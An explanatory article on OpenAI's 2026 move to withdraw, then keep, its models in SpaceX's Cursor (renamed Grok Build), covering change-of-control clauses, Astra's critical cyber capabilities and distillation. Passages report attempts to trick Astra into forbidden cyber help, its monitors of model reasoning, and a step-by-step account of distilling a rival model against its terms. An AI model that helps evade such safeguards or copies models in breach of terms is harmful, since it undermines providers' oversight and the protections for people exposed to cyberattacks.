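# OpenAI's decision to keep its models in SpaceX's Grok Build, formerly Cursor

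## What are Cursor and Grok Build, and who owns them?

Grok Build, formerly called Cursor, is an AI code editor owned by SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company. On 28 August 2026, two weeks after SpaceX bought the editor, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave notice that it would stop supplying it with AI models. SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build on 30 November. OpenAI's models were still available in it on 2 December, when OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX to keep them there.

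OpenAI gave notice in a short post on its website, *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, which proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. Pearl's *OpenAI and Grok Build (Formerly Cursor) Can Be Friends Again* (2026) reports that OpenAI later added the December news to the same post. There is less evidence about what happened on 12 November. AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) describes an extension with no end date, but Ehsan's *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* (2026) notes that SpaceX had not confirmed an extension. OpenAI's December wording supports the reports of an extension, because it says the agreement "keeps" its models available, which would be an odd way to describe bringing them back.

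### How an AI code editor handles a request

A code editor is a program for writing and changing software. An AI code editor connects to a language model, so a developer can describe a change in ordinary English, such as making an online shop lock an account after five wrong passwords, and have the model write the code.

The developer types that sentence and picks a model from a menu. Some of the models may belong to the editor's owner, and the rest are third-party models, made by other companies. Cursor became popular partly because it offered a wide choice of models, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as its own. OpenAI's current models are the GPT-6 family, which includes the Sol models and the more capable Astra line. Astra was still unreleased when OpenAI gave notice in August.

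The harness acts next. This is the software around the model that gives it files, tools and instructions and carries out its actions. The model needs it because a model on its own only takes in and returns text, and cannot open a file or run a program. The harness searches the project for the code that deals with passwords and combines it with the developer's sentence, the project's standing rules and a list of tools the model may use, such as one for opening another file or running the tests.

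The bundle then goes over the internet to the computers that run the chosen model. A third-party model runs on a service its maker controls or has licensed. The model may reply with a finished change or a call for one of the tools. If it calls for a tool, the harness runs the tool, sends back the result and waits for the next reply. Developers use the word "agent" for a system that repeats this loop many times with little supervision. Eventually the harness turns the model's answer into an edit, with lines to delete and add, and the developer accepts or rejects it.

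Cursor charges its users a monthly subscription and pays the makers of third-party models for the computing those users consume, the news site Semafor explained at the time of the acquisition. This is managed access, in which the user deals only with the editor, and the editor's owner holds the contract with the model's maker. An editor can also let users bring their own key, which means they open a paid account with the model's maker and enter the account's access code in the editor. OpenAI's notice concerned the contract behind managed access.

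The owner of an editor is therefore a customer of the AI labs, and Semafor described Cursor as among Anthropic's largest. The owner also competes with the labs, because whenever a user picks the owner's model over OpenAI's, the owner keeps money it would otherwise have paid OpenAI. Semafor argued that with Cursor's own models running on SpaceX's computers, SpaceX might collect both the subscription and the payment for the model.

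The labs also compete with Grok Build by selling their own harnesses. *SpaceX will officially acquire Cursor for $60 billion* (Nusca, 2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Microsoft's GitHub Copilot and Google's Jules as the rivals SpaceX had in mind. Anthropic also rents computing capacity in Colossus, Musk's data centre, so SpaceX earns something even from customers who prefer Anthropic's models.

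The editor's owner also controls the software that the model's answers pass through, so an owner that trains its own models could in principle keep those answers as training material. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Pearl notes that it is common in the industry and not illegal, but leading labs often forbid it in their terms of service. The concern is mild when the editor is independent and has only small models of its own, and much greater when it belongs to a company that builds a direct rival to OpenAI's models.

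### How SpaceX came to own Cursor

Cursor began as an editor made by Anysphere, a San Francisco start-up that Michael Truell, Sualeh Asif, Arvid Lunnemark and Aman Sanger founded in 2022. Most press reports use "Cursor" for both the company and the editor. By August 2026, OpenAI had worked with the company for nearly four years, almost its whole existence. OpenAI reportedly looked into buying the company in early 2025, according to a Fortune passage quoted in *SpaceX strikes a $60 billion deal for Cursor* (Nusca, 2026).

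SpaceX entered the AI business in February 2026 by acquiring xAI, Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok models, at a valuation of $250 billion, according to the financial data firm PitchBook (2026). Twitter, which Musk had bought and renamed X, is now part of SpaceX too. The combined company lacked a strong product for programmers.

On 21 April SpaceX announced that it had secured the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year, or else pay $10 billion for the two companies' joint work (Bloomberg Law, *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion*, 2026). Quartz (2026) reported that Cursor was then raising $2 billion from investors at a valuation above $50 billion. Its valuation at the end of 2025 was almost $30 billion.

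Both companies had reasons to combine. Cursor depended mainly on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also sold competing tools. The AI news site The Decoder thought this had probably made a rich owner more attractive. Cursor also gained access to SpaceX's large stock of AI chips, while xAI gained employees after losing dozens of engineers and data-training staff. The payments news site PYMNTS's *Cursor Brand Name May Not Survive SpaceX Acquisition* put more weight on customers, and described the price as the cost of "distribution it couldn't build". PitchBook's analysts were less impressed, and saw the deal as another large outlay by an AI business with no clear way to catch up with the leading labs.

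SpaceX says its shares began trading on 12 June, with an offer price of $135. Four days later it committed to the full purchase of Cursor, to be paid entirely in SpaceX stock. The merger agreement tied the number of shares to the stock's average price over the seven trading days before closing, so that Cursor's owners would receive about $60 billion worth however the price moved over the summer.

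Meanwhile xAI was becoming SpaceXAI. SpaceX used the new name in a June statement, and by July it was the division's usual name. On 8 July SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, which it had trained alongside Cursor, and offered it both in Cursor and in a separate product of its own, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

The merger closed on 14 August. Each Anysphere share was converted into 9.7142 SpaceX shares, and Anysphere continues as a wholly owned subsidiary of SpaceX. The price in the accounts differs from the one in the headlines. Ehsan puts the purchase itself at $42.5 billion, plus $23.4 billion in stock awards that employees must earn by staying. Accounting rules treat pay for future work as an ongoing expense, so SpaceX will keep recording part of the cost for years.

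The closing mattered to OpenAI because its agreement with Cursor contained a change-of-control clause, which lets one party cancel when the other gets a new owner. The clause gave OpenAI a limited time to decide whether to cancel.

### How large Cursor is

Cursor's revenue has grown so fast that estimates go out of date within months. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* cites the research firm's earlier figures of $65 million in November 2024, $100 million in February 2025 and $200 million that April. The Decoder reported annualised revenue of $2 billion in February 2026 and $3 billion by the end of April. Annualised revenue projects the current pace of sales over twelve months, so it is a poor guide to what customers paid over the past year.

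Cursor brought SpaceX $608 million in revenue in the roughly seven weeks between the closing and 30 September, according to 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site that cites SpaceX's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. At that rate, Cursor would bring in roughly $4.6 billion a year. This would mean that it kept growing through the summer, although revenue in a company's accounts and a start-up's annualised figure are not quite the same measure. Cursor supplied only about 8 percent of the $7.6 billion that SpaceX's AI segment took in that quarter.

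More than 3,000 customers were each paying at least $100,000 a year for Cursor in the spring, according to Bloomberg reporting that The Decoder cites. That comes to at least $300 million a year, and probably much more, since many must pay far above the minimum. Businesses of this size build a tool into their working routines and security reviews and cannot quickly replace a model or an editor, so they had the most to lose from a shutoff of OpenAI's models.

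### Two products called Grok Build

Before Cursor was renamed, xAI was already using the name Grok Build for its first coding agent, launched on 14 May 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Unveils First Coding Agent in Bid to Rival Anthropic* (2026) called the launch an attempt to catch up with Anthropic's Claude. The agent runs in a terminal, a text window where programmers type commands, and has no editor. xAI's *Introducing Grok Build* describes a mode for complex jobs in which the agent first writes a plan, which the user can approve, comment on step by step or rewrite before work starts. Only subscribers to xAI's more expensive subscription tiers could use the early test version. Version 1.0 followed on 7 August, a week before SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor.

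For three months, SpaceX owned two coding products with separate harnesses. On Monday 30 November, it put both under the Grok Build name. The Cursor desktop app became the Grok Build desktop app, and the terminal agent became its companion. The terminal agent kept its look but now runs on Cursor's harness, which Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, credited with having made Cursor popular. The terminal agent also gained models from Anthropic and Google and several open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. OpenAI's models were not among those added, and the agreement came two days later.

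The company claimed on X that it had rewritten the product "from scratch" and made it three to ten times faster, but the rewrite centred on the Agents Window, the screen from which a user directs several agents at once. According to 凤凰网, the new window no longer depends on the internals of VS Code, Microsoft's widely used editor, and can handle dozens or even hundreds of agents in parallel. The site also reports that a small team built it in weeks with help from Grok Build's own agents. The new window was still in open testing at the end of November. The editor, saved sessions and third-party models stayed the same, and SpaceX announced no price changes. The most visible difference for many teams is that from 7 December they must type @Build rather than @Cursor to call the tool from Slack or GitHub.

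### Doubts about the new name

At a meeting in early August, before the deal closed, Cursor's staff heard that SpaceX would probably phase out the Cursor name, according to a report by The Information that PYMNTS summarised. Some asked why Grok's branding should replace it. Truell had told them earlier in the year that SpaceXAI regarded the Cursor brand as an important asset. One person familiar with the plans said at the time that the coding assistant would not change its name immediately, and it kept the name for a little under four months.

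Outside the company, some in the industry met the renaming with "puzzlement and derision", in Pearl's words. Part of this was the usual objection to dropping a brand people like. Ehsan argued more specifically that developers had chosen Cursor partly because it seemed neutral about which model they used, and that an editor named after one model family can look like a way to lock them into it. Truell, now a senior vice president in SpaceX's AI division (called SpaceXSI in reports of the renaming), answered that the company was "continuing to double down" on model choice. SpaceX could not keep that promise alone, because on the day of the renaming its access to OpenAI's models still depended on an extension that OpenAI could end.

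### Musk and Altman

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, and Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, have a long-running quarrel. They founded OpenAI with several others in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk and Sam Altman are accusing each other of scamming investors*, recounts how Musk came to think the lab was falling behind, offered in 2018 to take control of it, and considered merging it into his car company, Tesla. Altman and other founders refused. Musk left the board and stopped his funding, having paid tens of millions of the roughly $1 billion he had pledged. In 2024 he sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that they had abandoned the nonprofit mission for commercial gain, and asked for $150 billion in damages for a charitable trust. OpenAI replied that he had turned against it only after failing to control it. In 2025 he led a group of investors that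 offered $97.4 billion for the company. The lawsuit failed in May 2026, when a jury found that Musk had sued too late. By July the two men were trading insults on X again, seven weeks before OpenAI sent SpaceX its notice about Cursor.

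## Why did OpenAI give notice in August 2026?

OpenAI said it was dropping Cursor because it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service. It cited a contract that Twitter had broken and terms that xAI had violated. It also said that its next model, Astra, made it more important to know how customers used its technology. Much of the four-paragraph statement can be checked against the calendar, older press reports and OpenAI's own posts about Astra.

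### The terms of the notice

On 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to "wind down" the contract and proposed ending Cursor's access on 12 November. Until then, Cursor's users would keep the OpenAI models they already had but get no new ones.

The shutoff date was only proposed, which left room for talks, and Cursor said talks were already under way that day. Some coverage, such as The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026), dropped the tentative wording and treated the date as settled.

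OpenAI also said it was giving the maximum notice its contract provided, so that developers could keep access for as long as possible. This is slightly odd, because notice periods usually set a minimum, to give the other side time to prepare, and a supplier that wants to be generous can give more. A maximum makes sense if OpenAI's right to cancel was about to expire.

### How the change-of-control clause worked

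A sale of a company's shares does not normally end the contracts it has signed. Without a special term, OpenAI would probably have had to keep supplying Cursor for the rest of the contract, even though a competitor now owned Cursor.

A change-of-control clause typically defines what counts as a new owner (say, a buyer of more than half the shares), names the party that may cancel the contract and sets a deadline for doing so. The deadline protects the acquired company, because without one the supplier could threaten to cancel for years. If the supplier misses the deadline, the contract continues as before. OpenAI therefore had to give notice in time or stay bound to a SpaceX subsidiary on terms it had negotiated with an independent start-up.

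OpenAI has not published the clause and described the window only as "limited", but the dates suggest that it was 90 days from the merger's closing. The merger took effect on 14 August, according to the regulatory filing cited in Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026), and 12 November is 90 days later. OpenAI gave notice 14 days after the closing, which left 76 days. State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026) also gives the 76-day figure.

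A 90-day period is much more common in contracts than a 76-day one. The likeliest explanation is that OpenAI had to end the contract within 90 days of the change of control and chose the last possible day. That would also fit its remark that it was holding the cancellation "to the latest date we can". But this is an inference from the number of days. The clause might instead set a deadline for sending the notice, with a separate rule for how long supply continues afterwards, and the 90-day interval could be a coincidence.

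The developers who would lose access had no say in the decision. The Next Web pointed out that European Union rules have let cloud customers switch providers on two months' notice since September 2025, but do not protect customers whose provider withdraws. Nobody has yet ruled on whether paid access to a language model counts as a cloud service under these rules.

The refusal to supply future models would hurt Cursor sooner than the November shutoff, which was eleven weeks away, because Astra was close to release. OpenAI did not say whether the contract entitled Cursor to new models during the notice period. Either the contract did not, or OpenAI believed it could refuse anyway.

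### The Twitter contract

OpenAI wrote that Twitter, after Musk acquired it, "broke the terms of our contract (alongside many others)", and linked to The New York Times' *Elon Musk Ramps Up A.I. Efforts, Even as He Warns of Dangers* (2023) as evidence. According to the article, OpenAI had been paying Twitter about $2 million a year for a feed of every tweet, which it used to help build ChatGPT. Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, learned of the arrangement in December, decided that OpenAI was paying too little and cut it off. Fox Business' *Elon Musk ramps up AI efforts as he warns of pitfalls* repeated the Times' account, so the price and the motive both come from the same two unnamed people.

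The cutoff is better documented because Musk announced it. Lokmat Times' *Musk pauses OpenAI access to Twitter database* (2022) quotes his tweet from early that December, where he wrote that he had just learned of OpenAI's access to Twitter's database for training and had "put that on pause for now". He said he needed to understand more about OpenAI's governance and revenue plans, but did not accuse OpenAI of breaking the agreement.

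The Times article that OpenAI linked to does not use the word "breach" or describe the contract's terms, so it does not settle whether Twitter broke the contract. If the contract let Twitter suspend the feed whenever it liked, Musk did not violate it. If the contract ran for a fixed period and OpenAI had kept up its payments, an overnight cutoff looks like a clear breach. OpenAI presumably still has the contract and may well be right about the breach.

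The words "alongside many others" also have some support, mostly from lawsuits. *Twitter is hit with another lawsuit under the Elon Musk regime* (Blumberg, 2022) reports a claim by Imply Data, a software supplier, that Twitter paid invoices of about $4.4 million under a contract running until 2024 and then stopped paying. Blumberg described the suit as the latest of several such complaints. These were allegations by suppliers seeking payment, but they fit OpenAI's description of a company that dropped commitments after its new owner arrived.

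Even if Twitter did breach the contract, the episode has limited bearing on Cursor. Twitter was supplying OpenAI, and the deal gave Twitter no OpenAI technology to misuse. At most, the episode shows that a company under Musk may walk away from an agreement he dislikes. OpenAI's move to cut off a supply to Musk in 2026 also bears an awkward resemblance to his cutting off a supply to OpenAI in 2022. The difference, by OpenAI's account, is that it used a contractual right and gave as much warning as the contract allowed.

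### xAI's violation, and the absence of a charge against Cursor

The xAI example is much closer to what OpenAI feared. OpenAI said Musk had admitted under oath earlier in the year that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service, a reference to his testimony about distilling its models. The business that makes Grok had misused model outputs, and it now had the same owner as Cursor.

Neither example involves any wrongdoing by Cursor, and OpenAI's case against supplying it was entirely about the new owner. OpenAI wrote of its "enormous respect" for Cursor's team. *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, says that nobody had accused Cursor of misusing OpenAI's models. Some reports confused who had done what. The Next Web wrote that, according to OpenAI, "SpaceX's acquisition of Twitter" had breached its terms. But Musk bought Twitter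 years before it became part of SpaceX, and OpenAI objected to what Twitter did after the purchase, not to the purchase itself.

In its statement, OpenAI linked these old grievances to Cursor through the issue of contracts. It said that with a partner as large as SpaceX it typically relies on a custom contract to enforce its terms of service and keep the integration safe "at scale". Such a contract gives little protection if the partner does not honour it.

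This worry is reasonable, but it does not by itself justify giving notice. Companies that distrust each other often sign contracts, and they include audits, technical limits and penalties because of that distrust. OpenAI did not explain why a stricter contract with SpaceX would fail. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that OpenAI signed a new contract with SpaceX in December.

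### Why Astra raised the stakes

OpenAI wrote that it had "a new level of accountability" for making sure customers used Astra within its terms. The sentence links to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which it published on 7 August, three weeks before the notice.

The post announced that OpenAI could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. The term comes from its Preparedness Framework, a policy for deciding which safeguards a model needs as it becomes more capable. A model can reach the Critical level in two ways:

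- It finds flaws that nobody knew about in many well-defended real-world systems, and builds working attacks on them, without human help.
- It devises and carries out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, from start to finish, when given only a general goal.

OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, its best released model at the time, one level lower, at High.

Most of the safeguards in the August post applied inside OpenAI. The company set up isolated test environments, restricted network and tool access, strengthened protection for the files that make up the model and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new rules. Automated monitors read the model's written reasoning and could trigger a security response to risky activity. OpenAI also planned tests with government agencies and safety organisations. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model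 citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until suitable safeguards were in place. OpenAI was therefore already holding Astra back from everyone before it refused the model to Cursor, so it is unlikely to have invented the safety concern to justify that refusal.

OpenAI discussed customers further in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, four days after the notice. By then, it had concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. In one expert-led test, Astra built a chain of attacks that escaped a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a single file. In another test, on 20 recently disclosed flaws in the browser component V8, it found and used two more that nobody had reported.

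Training the model to refuse dangerous requests helped but did not solve the problem. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI therefore added safeguards that depend on who is asking. It refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk, and its monitoring of them takes in more context. At first, only "a handful of partners" (Fortune, 2026) would test the most advanced cyber abilities, with wider access for defensive work to follow.

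These safeguards are harder to run through another company's tool. When a developer uses ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI can see the account and its history. Under managed access, OpenAI's customer is Cursor, not the developer. Suppose a developer splits an attack on a hospital's network into harmless-looking coding jobs and spreads them over a dozen sessions. OpenAI can connect the jobs only if Cursor sends a stable label for that user with each request. OpenAI also needs that label, or Cursor's help, to block the developer without blocking Cursor's other users.

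The harness makes this harder still, because it writes part of every request and carries out the model's actions on machines that OpenAI does not control. One consequence, according to OpenAI, is that if its monitor pauses a task running through the API, the connection that other companies' software uses, the task stops. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may get a chance to review the action and continue.

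OpenAI did not make this argument explicitly in its notice, and it has not said what information Cursor passed on about its users. IDC noted that developers who bring their own key have a direct contract with OpenAI, which could make it easier to trace misuse and enforce the terms. It also noted that this route would stay open after the shutoff. A company worried about who was using its models, and for what, might well close managed access and leave this route open.

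However, any tool that resells access to a model creates this difficulty, and Cursor did so when it was independent. The Astra reason explains why OpenAI had become less willing to take risks with partners in general, but its reasons for doubting SpaceX in particular had to come from Twitter and xAI.

### Musk's and Truell's replies

Musk replied on X early the next morning that he "couldn't care less", according to Shah and Kalia's Reuters report, *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*. He called Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, "untrustworthy" and repeated his charge that they had stolen a nonprofit. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Cancels Cursor Partnership Citing Distrust of Elon Musk* quotes more of the post, including the nicknames "Scam Altman and Greg Stockman", and notes that Musk plans to appeal the verdict in his lawsuit. In the passages the two outlets quoted, he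 did not dispute what OpenAI had said about Twitter or xAI.

Michael Truell, the Cursor co-founder who now worked for Musk, was more conciliatory. He said the company was talking to OpenAI to resolve the issue. In his post, quoted by Tuoi Tre News, he wrote that Cursor had been among OpenAI's earliest users and had trusted its platform to be "neutral infrastructure for our business".

Truell objected that a supplier of something as basic as a language model should treat its customers alike, whoever owns them, as a power company does. Many developers would sympathise, since they had built their work on the same assumption. But Cursor had signed a contract that let OpenAI leave if Cursor changed owners, though it may never have expected OpenAI to use that clause.

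### Was the notice a competitive move?

OpenAI's statement does not mention Codex, its own coding tool. IDC thought the withdrawal would strengthen Codex because developers would lose a leading rival tool for using OpenAI's models. IDC argued that this advantage helped explain why OpenAI was willing to give up the revenue.

There was also a precedent for a lab pulling back from an AI coding tool that a competitor was about to own. When OpenAI moved to buy Windsurf, Anthropic restricted Windsurf's access to its Claude models.

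SpaceX's aims were also public. Four days before the notice, Pearl (2026), in *Not ‘Used to Losing’*, summarised a report by The Information about Musk's first meeting with all of Cursor's staff. According to the report, which was based on five anonymous insiders, Musk told the staff that xAI had "fallen behind" and that he had bought Cursor to catch up with rivals, which included OpenAI.

But withdrawing its models would have cost OpenAI revenue. Cursor was one of its five largest customers by revenue in early 2026, and in the spring OpenAI estimated that Cursor would bring in more than $1 billion a year, according to WIRED reporting retold in 凤凰网科技's *与马斯克断交，OpenAI失去了一家10亿美元大客户* (2026). OpenAI's total revenue was running above $40 billion a year, so roughly 2.5 percent of it was at stake while the company prepared to go public in 2027. OpenAI would have recovered some of that money through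 Codex subscriptions and developers using their own API keys. It could afford the loss, but a company would not normally accept one that size just to inconvenience a rival tool.

The timing also suggests that OpenAI wasn't simply trying to protect Codex. OpenAI had supplied Cursor while the two tools competed, and gave notice only after Cursor changed owners. If it had wanted to keep its models out of a rival tool, it would also have had reason to object to developers using their own keys there.

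The two explanations overlap, though. A rule against training rival models on OpenAI's outputs protects OpenAI from competition, and if SpaceX broke it, the harm to OpenAI would be a better Grok. On this point, distrusting SpaceX is nearly the same as not wanting to help a competitor. Only the concern about cyberattacks through Astra clearly goes beyond OpenAI's commercial interests.

The risk of distillation didn't force OpenAI to give notice either. Anthropic faced a similar risk, yet within hours it promised more capacity for its models in Cursor. State of AI argued that Anthropic's own terms gave it even broader grounds to leave, but that Anthropic depended on computing power bought from SpaceX. A lab evidently tolerates more risk when it has more to lose by leaving.

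The notice may also have been partly a bargaining step. If OpenAI had let the window close, it would have lost its right to cancel and most of its power to ask for better terms. Giving notice avoided that, and the word "proposed" left the outcome open. The Next Web doubted that OpenAI had much leverage, because Cursor already offered Grok 4.5 on every plan, and Truell played down how much his users relied on OpenAI's models. But even if OpenAI had only modest leverage, it had reason to use it before the window closed.

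This last reading fits the record best, although no document confirms it. OpenAI had a partly documented reason to distrust SpaceX, a commercial reason not to help it and a deadline to decide before new terms could be worked out. The quarrel between Musk and Altman surely made the decision easier, but it does not seem to have ruled out a deal. Welch (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says Elon Musk Is a ‘Bully’* that Altman called Musk a "bully" in an interview in early October, five weeks before the proposed shutoff, and said that he would "of course" still work with him.

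## Could SpaceX train Grok on the outputs of OpenAI's models?

SpaceX could technically train Grok on the outputs of OpenAI's models, since its editor can keep the answers that pass through it, but OpenAI's terms forbid this. Musk has admitted that xAI trained Grok partly on OpenAI's models, but nobody has published evidence that SpaceX or Cursor used answers from the editor to do so.

### How distillation works

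In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani et al., 2025) traces the idea back at least to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and notes that OpenAI sells distillation as a service. Labs routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes this authorised use from "adversarial" distillation, in which someone copies a model's abilities without its maker's permission.

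A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and before each token it gives every possible next token a probability. In the classical form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues made popular in 2015, the student learns from all of these probabilities. Suppose the teacher is writing the code that locks a shop customer's account after five wrong passwords, and has reached the comparison sign. It might give ">=" a probability of 70 percent, "==" 20 percent and ">" 10 percent, while the untrained student gives them 50, 30 and 20. Training adjusts the student to shrink the gap, which the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures:

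$$L_{\text{classical}} = \sum_t \sum_v p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \log \frac{p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_S(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*<sub>&lt;t</sub> is the text written so far, *v* runs over every possible next token, and *p*<sub>T</sub> and *p*<sub>S</sub> are the teacher's and student's probabilities. For the comparison sign, the divergence is about 0.085. It would be zero if the student's probabilities matched the teacher's exactly. The teacher's probabilities for the less likely tokens help train the student because they show that "==" is almost right and a semicolon makes no sense.

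A competitor rarely gets to see these numbers, since labs can withhold them, partly to hinder distillation. With only the text, the procedure is:

1. Collect prompts and the teacher's answers to them.
2. Filter out the bad answers. For code, this can mean running the project's tests and discarding whatever fails.
3. Fine-tune the student, which means training it further, so that it gives a higher probability to each token of the remaining answers.

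The third step minimises the cross-entropy:

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_t \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The student now gets only the token the teacher wrote, ">=". But over many similar prompts the teacher will write "==" about a fifth of the time, so the student can learn the same proportions from how often each token appears. The second formula, averaged over the teacher's unfiltered answers, equals the first plus a constant. Withholding the probabilities therefore makes distillation slower and more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

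A teacher model can also help by grading the student's answers or choosing which examples the student trains on, without supplying any text to imitate.

### What Musk said under oath

Musk testified in a federal court in California on 30 April 2026, during the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk testifies that xAI trained Grok on OpenAI models* reports that he was asked whether xAI had used distillation on OpenAI's models to train Grok. He answered that it was a general practice among AI companies. Pressed on whether that meant "yes", he said, "Partly."

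Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) also interpreted Musk's answer as an admission that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models "to some extent". In that answer, Musk did not specify which OpenAI models xAI used, how much text it collected, which versions of Grok were trained on it or whether the practice had stopped.

According to the two press accounts, Musk admitted distillation. OpenAI's August notice cited a violation of its terms, which is OpenAI's own conclusion but probably correct, given what the terms forbid. xAI might have a defence if it had not agreed to those terms and had used only ChatGPT answers that other people had posted on the web, but Musk is not reported to have claimed this.

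His point about general practice has some support, though a common practice can still break a contract. TechCrunch wrote that tech workers had widely assumed American labs distilled one another's models. The labs also accuse one another of breaking terms. WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI’s Models* reports that Anthropic blocked OpenAI's access to its Claude coding models in August 2025 over an alleged violation, and later cut off xAI's use of its models for coding.

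### What the terms of service forbid

OpenAI's consumer terms, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibit using outputs to develop competing models, according to ConductAtlas' *ai model training data use*. OpenAI spelled out the ban in much more detail in new usage policies that took effect on 20 November. According to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a developer who wants to build a substitute for OpenAI's models may not use them or their outputs to create training data or practice tasks, to grade or rank answers, or to select data. The ban also covers work done for someone else, even by a company that trains no model of its own. It would therefore apply to an editor company that prepared data for a sister company to train on.

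OpenAI says in its notice that its terms are "similar to xAI's own", but it doesn't quote xAI's terms. If that is right, xAI forbids its customers to do what Musk said xAI had partly done to OpenAI. SpaceX could then hardly argue that such bans are unreasonable, but the similarity doesn't affect whether xAI broke OpenAI's terms.

Cursor also had a custom contract with OpenAI, which neither company has published. Its wording matters because a contract generally binds only the companies that sign it, and Anysphere makes the editor while SpaceXAI trains Grok. A carefully written contract would extend the ban to every company in the SpaceX group and make Anysphere responsible for any data it passed on.

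### Breaking a contract and breaking the law

No law specifically forbids distillation, and copyright gives OpenAI little help. In its *business terms*, OpenAI assigns to the customer "all our right, title, and interest, if any" in the output, so it would struggle to sue as the output's owner. The words "if any" are there because text that no human wrote may have no copyright owner. But a customer who owns the output can still have promised not to train a rival model on it, and if the customer breaks that promise, OpenAI can sue for breach of contract or stop supplying the customer.

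Other laws might apply if someone obtained the outputs by deception. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities. A code editor that pays for access under its own name isn't using that kind of deception.

American policy has also focused on foreign companies. In a June report, the think tank CNAS (2026) counts evading a provider's contractual controls as unauthorised access, but in the context of building models for a foreign adversary. OpenAI supports legislation that would let the US government identify and punish foreign actors who extract models' abilities. Neither would cover a dispute between two American companies, so OpenAI is left to rely on its contract.

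### Why an editor's records are so useful

Suppose a developer asks an OpenAI model in the editor to add the account lock. The editor can record the request, the files the harness sent with it, the model's answer and the test results. It can also record whether the developer kept the answer, changed "five" to a setting that the shop's owner can adjust, or deleted it all and tried another model.

A code editor's owner gets real tasks from its customers, who also pay for the answers and judge them, whereas someone distilling a model through fake accounts has to invent realistic tasks, pay for the answers and work out which ones are good. AIxploria's *Grok V9-Medium* describes Cursor's data as including edits across many files, large reorganisations of code, and developers' decisions to accept, reject or modify a model's suggestions. A model can be trained to imitate the answers developers kept,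 and to prefer their corrected versions over the original answers.

A ban on distillation would still leave SpaceX with much of what makes Cursor's data useful for training. SpaceX could take only a developer's request and files, have Grok write its own solution, and reward it when the tests pass. This is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. It would raise questions about customers' privacy settings, but it would not copy anything an OpenAI model wrote.

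A rough calculation shows how much OpenAI text an editor might handle. Assume that it receives one billion requests a month, that OpenAI's models answer 5 percent of them, and that an answer averages 500 tokens. These are round numbers chosen for illustration, not estimates of Cursor's traffic:

1,000,000,000 × 0.05 = 50,000,000 answers a month

50,000,000 × 500 = 25,000,000,000 tokens a month

Anthropic counted a little over 16 million exchanges in the three Chinese labs' campaigns combined. On these assumptions, the editor would handle three times as many OpenAI answers every month. Even if developers kept only 30 percent of them, that would be 15 million answers a month approved by working programmers.

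Twenty-five billion tokens a month is still small next to the data used to train a large model from scratch. At that rate, reaching one trillion would take 40 months. The total also depends heavily on answer length, since an agent working on a large task can easily write ten times as much. The answers would matter most in the later stages of training, when a lab uses a smaller amount of carefully chosen material to teach a model particular kinds of work.

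### What SpaceXAI said about Grok 4.5

SpaceXAI acknowledged Cursor's part in training Grok 4.5 in the launch post quoted in PYMNTS's *SpaceX Debuts Expanded Version of Grok AI Model*. In Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026), Cursor described the model as its most powerful yet and the first it had built for more than software engineering.

The news site NeuronFeed reported that the training used "trillions of tokens of Cursor data". AIxploria wrote that Musk had earlier confirmed that a coding model then called V9-Medium used extensive Cursor data. Neither site explains what "Cursor data" includes. It could mean customers' requests and code, records of their edits, answers from Cursor's Composer models or third-party models, or some mixture. If the figure of trillions is right, answers from OpenAI's models are unlikely to make up most of the data,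 because the code sent with a request is usually far longer than the answer.

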